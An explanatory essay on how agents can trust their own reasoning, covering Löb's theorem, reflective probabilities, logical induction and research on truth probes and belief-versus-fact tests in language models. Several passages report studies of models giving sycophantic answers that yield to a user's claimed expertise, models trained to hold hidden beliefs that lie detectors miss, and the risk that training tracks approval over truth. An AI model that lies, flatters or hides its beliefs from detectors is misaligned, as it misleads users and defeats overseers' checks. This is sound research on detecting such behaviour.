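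Löb's theorem helps agents to trust each other in some situations. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies programs that can read each other's code. One of them cooperates only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other program will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Because of how they work, both will find a sufficiently short proof that they will cooperate if one exists, and will then cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists. This argument relies on the proof causing the programs to cooperate, so it doesn't apply to a claim like "this bridge will hold", where a proof has no effect on the outcome.

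The theorem is less of a problem for an agent that can act on good evidence. If its proofs about bridges have been right 9,999 times out of 10,000, it can reasonably expect the next one to be right too. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that hypothetical systems that estimate quantities from heuristic arguments might be able to trust themselves, because Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to them. It adds that nobody yet understands such systems well enough to investigate this properly.

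### Almost knowing one's own probabilities

Using probabilities doesn't by itself get rid of the liar paradox. Suppose sentence 41 reads "The probability I give sentence 41 is below 50%", and the robot always knows its own probabilities exactly. Then it can't consistently give the sentence any probability. If it gives a probability below 50%, it knows the sentence is true, so it should give it 100%. If it gives 50% or more, it knows the sentence is false, so it should give it 0%.

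In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a very small imprecision solves this problem. Let P(A) be the agent's probability for A, and let P('A') be the expression the agent uses when it thinks about that probability. Their reflection condition is that for all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P('A') < b) = 1.

An agent that gives rain a probability of 30% is then certain that its probability is between 29% and 31%, and even between 29.999% and 30.001%, but it doesn't have to be certain that the probability is exactly 30%. The probability of sentence 41 now has to be exactly 50%. The agent is certain that this probability is within any given margin of 50%, however small, but only 50% confident that it is below 50%. This matches the agent's 50% confidence in sentence 41, so there is no contradiction.

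The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held the workshop where the four worked on this result, and its *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The four proved that suitable probabilities exist but did not show how to calculate them. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead extends Kripke's construction to sentences about probability.

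*Logical Induction* (2016) added a method that a computer could carry out in principle, but far too slowly to be useful. The method assigns probabilities to logical and mathematical sentences and revises them every day. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain it as a market in which a share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the sentence's probability. Roughly, the prices must not allow any efficient trading strategy with limited risk to earn unlimited profits.

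Suppose each day has its own version of sentence 41, which reads "Today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true, so a trader could make money by buying it. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false, so a trader could make money by selling it. To keep traders from profiting this way forever, the price has to approach 50 cents, and traders must find it hard to tell which side of 50 cents it is on.

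Such an agent also comes to trust its future self. If it learned that it would be more than 90% confident in some claim next year, it would already be at least about 90% confident now. This is much closer to "whatever I come to believe is probably true" than anything Löb's theorem allows for proofs. However, the guarantees hold only in the long run, so the agent might still be badly calibrated when it has to act. If it gives a probability of about 80% to infinitely many sentences in a series, then about 80% of those sentences are true, provided that this frequency converges.

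Researchers are still working on trust between agents. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski describes self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification. A project described on MATS's *Abram Demski* page models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, to study when one should trust the other. *Tiling Without Omniscience* examines a theorem by Demski and two co-authors that assumes an agent can predict without error what its future self will judge best. Any error in this prediction weakens the theorem's guarantee by the same amount, so the agent has to keep improving at predicting itself.

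### Would a restricted concept be enough?

Most of the generalisations a robot needs are about beliefs that don't themselves mention truth. Examples are that accurate maps get people to the airport, that everything in the manual is true, and that old notes are right 70% of the time. To think these things, the robot needs a notion of truth for claims about roads, fuses and eggs. The first truth predicate in Tarski's hierarchy would cover all of these claims.

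A robot needs more from a concept of truth if it has to assess reports about other reports. Two robots that each say the other's reports are false are in the same position as Dean and Nixon in Kripke's example, which a hierarchy of truth predicates handles badly. Kripke's and Perlis's versions handle such reports well unless they turn out to be ungrounded. None of these notions of truth would let a robot prove that everything it will ever prove is true, but it may not need such a proof if it can rely on its track record.

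A robot that corrects its own mistakes should believe that at least one of its beliefs is false. This belief also applies to itself, which can make it paradoxical. Kripke tells a story in which Bertrand Russell asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell considered this the only falsehood Moore had ever uttered. Kripke points out that if Russell was right about everything else Moore had said, Moore's answer was paradoxical rather than false. Similarly, the robot's belief is paradoxical only if all its other beliefs are true. If even one of them is false, the belief is grounded and true. A robot with thousands of beliefs about a busy household probably has another false one, so it probably avoids the paradox.

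## Do trained language models have a general notion of truth?

An engineer could build one of these restricted notions of truth into a robot, but nobody writes a language model's concepts by hand. The model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and is then usually trained further to be a helpful assistant. If it has a notion of truth, it acquired it during training, and researchers have to look for it. Some examine the numbers inside the model, and others ask it questions.

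### How a truth probe works

When a model reads a sentence, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and a list of 4,096 numbers for each word. A linear probe tests whether a single weighted sum of these numbers can separate true sentences from false ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, built their probes in four steps:

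1. Collect sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false.
2. Run each sentence through the model and record the activations h at the final full stop, where the model can draw on all the earlier words.
3. Subtract the average μ over all the sentences.
4. Find weights w that bring σ(w · (h − μ)) close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

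The probe's weights define a "truth direction" in the space of activations. Researchers then test the probe on new sentences and usually report its AUROC, which measures how well it separates true sentences from false ones. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks every true sentence above every false one, 0.5 means it does no better than chance, and 0 means it ranks every false sentence above every true one.

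A probe trained only on sentences without "not" can fail on sentences with it. Suppose each sentence had only two activations. The first is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. The second is the same, except that its sign flips for sentences with "not". The two activations are always equal in the training sentences, so the probe might give them weights of 1 and 2. It then scores "Paris is in France" at 1 + 2 = 3 and correctly classifies it as true. But it scores "Paris is not in Australia" at 1 − 2 = −1, so it classifies this true sentence as false.

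Early methods for finding a truth direction in language models had trouble with negation. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues showed how to find one without labelling any sentences, by searching for a direction that gave a claim and its negation probabilities adding up to about 1. The next year Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled sentences and got high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added some, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Burns's method turned out to be fragile in the same way. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's 2023 probes carried over between topics and sentence structures, although the direction for sentences about cities still seemed to differ from the one for their negations.

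Poulis and colleagues found that how well a truth probe generalizes depends heavily on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on simple sentences about cities classified such sentences almost perfectly from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 it got nearly all the negated sentences backwards. By the middle layers, a probe trained on the same simple sentences worked on the negated ones too. The model seems to compute something like the second number in the toy example before it computes the first.

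### Four conditions for a belief

A probe that separates true sentences from false ones hasn't necessarily found anything like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about matters on which the model ought to be right.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys logic and probability, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change it.
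- **Uniformity:** it works the same way for different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to work out what to write.

They ask for accuracy rather than reasonableness partly because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet.

Truth directions are accurate for simple facts, but less so for sentences that take several steps to check. In one task, Poulis and colleagues used sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on such sentences scored 0.82, while one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. Probes for sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three. But a model that can do a sum in writing may not have worked out the answer by the full stop, so the probe may be applied too early. The models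 were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

The evidence that these directions are coherent is mixed. In the middle layers, they work for sentences with "not" and "and", but they are more sensitive to wording than a belief should be. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before each sentence made the directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original ones. Models' reports of their own confidence also lack coherence. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that these reports violate basic axioms of probability.

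### One direction or many?

For a general notion of truth, the most important requirement is uniformity, which means that a model tracks truth in the same way across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model could track truth about cities in one way and truth about sums in another and still have beliefs in some sense. But it would lack a general notion of truth, like an AI with one routine for catching mistakes about its battery and another for mistakes about doors.

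Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, looked for a general truth direction in Llama-3.3-70B using statements about definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). A probe trained on any one of these also worked well on the other four. This is fairly good evidence of something general, though perhaps not of correspondence with the world, since the statements about fiction don't describe real events. The probes may have picked up something closer to "the correct thing to say on this subject".

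The same probes failed almost completely on sycophantic answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The researchers asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who preferred a different answer and claimed, for example, to have a PhD in mathematics. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Some of these switches may not have been lies, because an expert's opinion is evidence and could have changed which answer the model judged correct. In those cases, the probes would have had no lie to detect.

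A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has general truth directions as well as more specialised ones. But in one dataset, the model was told to pretend to be dishonest. Because the user expected false statements, the researchers labelled true ones as lies. A direction that matches the labels on both that dataset and ordinary facts can't simply track literal truth.

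A more basic problem with training a probe on every subject at once is that it can succeed even if the model has no general notion of truth. Suppose one activation is +1 for true sentences about cities, −1 for false ones, and 0 for all other sentences, and a second activation does the same for sums. Adding the two activations gives a perfect probe for both subjects, even though the model has nothing that covers both. A probe trained only on cities would not use the second activation and would do no better than chance on sums. Success on a subject the probe was not trained on is therefore better evidence of a general notion than the success of a single probe trained on every subject.

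Tests suggest that models use the specialised directions rather than the general one. Ying and colleagues changed the activations of a smaller Llama model along each direction while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the probability of a right answer to that of a wrong one. The specialised directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, and the general one lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and the general direction also reflected sycophancy, which has little to do with factual questions. Still, Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of the specialised ones, and that the model uses those instead.

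More capable models may represent truth more consistently. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that not every model has a consistent truth direction, and that having one is closely related to the model's capability. Probing requires access to a model's activations, so most of this evidence comes from openly available models that are much less capable than the best ones.

### True, likely or approved?

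Researchers can train and test probes only on claims whose truth is settled. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nearly all the true ones are also easy to verify online, believed by most Westerners, and accepted by scientists. A probe might have found any of these properties instead of truth. Requiring coherence doesn't rule them out, since what most people believe is also roughly coherent.

To separate rival readings, one needs cases where they disagree. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, constructed three sets of them:

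- **Likelihood:** the model first sees several questions with wrong answers, and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. The wrong answer to the next question is then the more likely one.
- **A character's belief:** the model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not express it.
- **Compliance:** the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. "(13)" is right but disobeys the instruction, and "[11]" is wrong but obeys it.

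They also had models play 15 characters who deny well-known facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They then placed a true and a false answer after the same description of the character, and checked whether each probe could tell which was true. The scores for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B were as follows:

| What the probe learned from | Role-play | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
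|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompts | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The model's replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Simple statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probes in the first three rows nearly always rated the wrong answer in square brackets as more truthful than the right one in round brackets, as their compliance scores show. Every earlier probe the researchers tried failed at least one test. The last row shows their own probe. They also trained it on cases where the instructions demanded a false answer, so that it could not succeed by detecting obedience.

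This is encouraging because it shows the model has a direction that tracks something better than likelihood or obedience. But passing all three tests isn't enough. In another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed them almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on the role-play answers, so it must have been tracking something nobody had thought of.

The tests of the new probe also don't rule out one alternative, that it detects which answers are likely to be approved rather than which are true. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model answers correctly in its usual role as an assistant, so the true answer was always the one the assistant would normally give. If training had taught the assistant to give whatever answers its evaluators approve, a probe that detected likely approval would have passed every test.

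A more informative test of probes would use models whose normal answers differ from what they believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) used 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models simply instructed to lie. Another AI that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 82%, but this was partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

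### Why would predicting text produce a truth direction?

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple explanation of why a system that learns only to predict text would keep track of truth. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to write that the Earth is flat, so a model that can identify the first claim as false can better predict the second.

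Even in news articles, mentions of events that definitely didn't happen have a slight tendency to appear together. In one sample, only 2.09% of event mentions were of this kind. If they were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be of this kind about 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%.

They then trained small networks on an artificial language in which every example states two facts, such as two people's nationalities. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that has memorised the facts still doesn't know which kind of example it is reading. If there are very many possible answers, working this out from the first fact saves it

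H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second. That is a full bit if half the examples are correct, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, the networks developed a truth direction. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and the direction appeared suddenly after about 7,500.

In the simplest of these networks, the fact the network predicts and the fact in the text partly cancel when they match. A later step uses the smaller signal that remains to make the next prediction more confident. In this artificial world, the "true" answer is just the one that usually follows a given subject. Comparing the text with the network's memory helps to predict what an unreliable writer will write next, but it doesn't test whether that memory is right.

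Larger models behave as this explanation predicts. Llama3-8B was about four and a half times as likely to complete a sentence correctly after two true sentences as after two false ones. When the researchers pushed its activations along the truth direction after false sentences, the correct answer tended to become more likely again. This is clearer evidence that a model uses its truth direction than Ying and colleagues found, but the researchers both derived and tested the direction on sentences about which languages people speak.

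If truth affects a model mainly by making text predictable, the model might treat an equally predictable falsehood the same way. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one produced by an error generator. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to that solution and every wrong one the generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

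With random errors, the share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters. When a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, it was 48.8%, slightly below half because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth even against random errors. A different false rule, though also consistent, did slightly worse than the truth, and Krestnikov couldn't explain why. These models are tiny by current standards, but the results suggest that learning from text can remove careless mistakes and leave a consistent misconception in place, which a probe would then classify as true.

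### "Do I believe that?"

Behavioural tests measure whether models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. A question in a benchmark by Suzgun and colleagues might read: "I believe that the Sun goes round the Earth. Do I believe that the Sun goes round the Earth?" The right answer is yes, even though the belief is false.

*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a publisher's summary from Nature Asia, describes a study that put about 13,000 questions to 24 models. Newer models (GPT-4o, from May 2024, and later) were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user stated it in the first person. For beliefs in the third person ("Mary believes that..."), the reduction was only 1.6%. For older models, the figures were 38.6% and 15.5%.

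The models had trouble with beliefs attributed to "I" but not with those attributed to "Mary", which suggests that they can separate belief from fact. With "I", they tended to correct the user instead of answering the question.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, support this explanation. They repeated the first-person test on ten openly available models, including some from 2026, with 18 phrases. For "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap rose to 50 points for "I vaguely remember", but for "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate when the claim was false. On questions about false claims, models were right 25.1% of the time when they checked the claim in their written reasoning and 75.8% of the time when they didn't.

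For "believe" and three similar phrases, telling the models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, and telling them to check lowered it to 37.2%. So newer models still make this mistake, but they mostly seem to be answering the wrong question rather than being unable to answer the right one. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading closed models, which may do better.

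Other researchers have looked for the mechanism. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Models with about 7 billion parameters could report both colours. The researchers copied small parts of the activations from one text to another and found two components:

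- One holds a colour. Replacing it changed the answer about as strongly whether the question was about Anna or about reality.
- The other is active at the question and selects whose colour to report. Replacing it switched the answer between Anna's colour and the real one, without bringing in a colour from the other text.

Nothing in the first component marks "blue" as a belief or as false. Such a model can track belief and fact separately without representing that Anna is wrong, much as a child could know where Sally will look without having the idea of a mistake. "Reality" here is only what the text states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that could separately read a character's belief and the true state of the story in two other models. It also cautions that the strongest models, which match people on many tests of this kind, still make mistakes after simple changes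 to the format.

### Do these models have beliefs at all?

Some philosophers and linguists think that language models can't have a concept of truth, so all this research is looking for something that doesn't exist. Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, argue that chatbots have no relation to reality. If someone says it is raining, a person can check by looking outside, but ChatGPT only continues text. They add that it has no preferences or private beliefs to bring to a judgment. They conclude that it lacks the concept of truth, and so can't believe, know or even lie.

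The point about looking outside the text applies best to a model that only produces text. An agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message has checked a claim against something other than text about programs. Even without tools, what a model learned about Paris depends on Paris, through the people who wrote about it. Under causal or teleological accounts of meaning, that link may be enough for the model's statements to be about Paris. It is harder to settle whether a model has preferences of its own, but being right doesn't require them, since a thermometer can be right about the temperature without any.

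Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, grant that a model may represent the world, but point out that not every representation is a belief. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it hasn't, because truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs and not for imagination. The internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text seem to have a different standard, because they are defective only if they make its predictions worse. An inaccurate but simpler picture of the world would meet that standard if it predicted the text better.

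Hofweber and colleagues think further training can change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are supposed to achieve, and those states can become beliefs. But raters can reward only what they take to be true, so the new standard may be the raters' approval rather than truth.

The argument about text prediction may also have an implausible consequence. If the standard for judging a state could come only from the final goal of the process that shaped it, human beliefs, which evolution shaped, would be defective only when they reduced the number of offspring. It seems better to say that a state can have the job of matching the world even if that serves a further purpose, just as a heart has the job of pumping blood even though pumping serves survival. On this view, a model trained only on text could have beliefs too.

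Role-play raises a different problem, because the same model can write as a climate scientist and as someone who thinks climate change is a hoax. Von Klinski and colleagues take the model's default beliefs to be the answers the assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. This is sensible for detecting lies, but an agent relies on its beliefs when it acts, so one also has to check that the model still relies on its default beliefs while playing someone else. A good test would be to have the model play a flat-earther with a tool for planning flights, since it would have to plan routes using either a globe or a flat map.

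### The word "true" and the concept

On Suzgun and colleagues' benchmark, the newer models correctly judged about 91% of true statements and 91% of false ones. Current assistants can also draw the right conclusions from generalisations such as "everything in the manual is true". A deflationist would count that as most of what it takes to have the concept of truth.

Using the word "true" correctly differs from having an internal variable that tracks truth. Ravfogel and colleagues' small networks developed such a variable even though their artificial language had no word for "true". Conversely, without using the direction that a probe finds, a model could learn from examples when people call a sentence true.

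Applying the concept of truth to one's own beliefs is a further step. There is some evidence that models can do this for single answers. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, work from 2022 found that they can often estimate how likely their answers are to be correct. But, as with models trained to state their confidence, these estimates may only reflect how hard the question is. A model could also write "some of what I learned in training is false" only because people have often written this about language models.

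A general concept of truth should make a difference when the model doesn't know which of its beliefs are wrong. Suppose it answers 20 unrelated questions with an average confidence of 95%, then learns from a reliable source that exactly three of the answers are wrong. Its average confidence should fall to 85%, and it should be more reluctant to rely on the doubtful answers in later work. If the concept is connected with the truth direction, the activations for those answers should shift too. If the model apologised for its three mistakes but kept using all 20 answers as before, it would only have shown that it can use the word "true".
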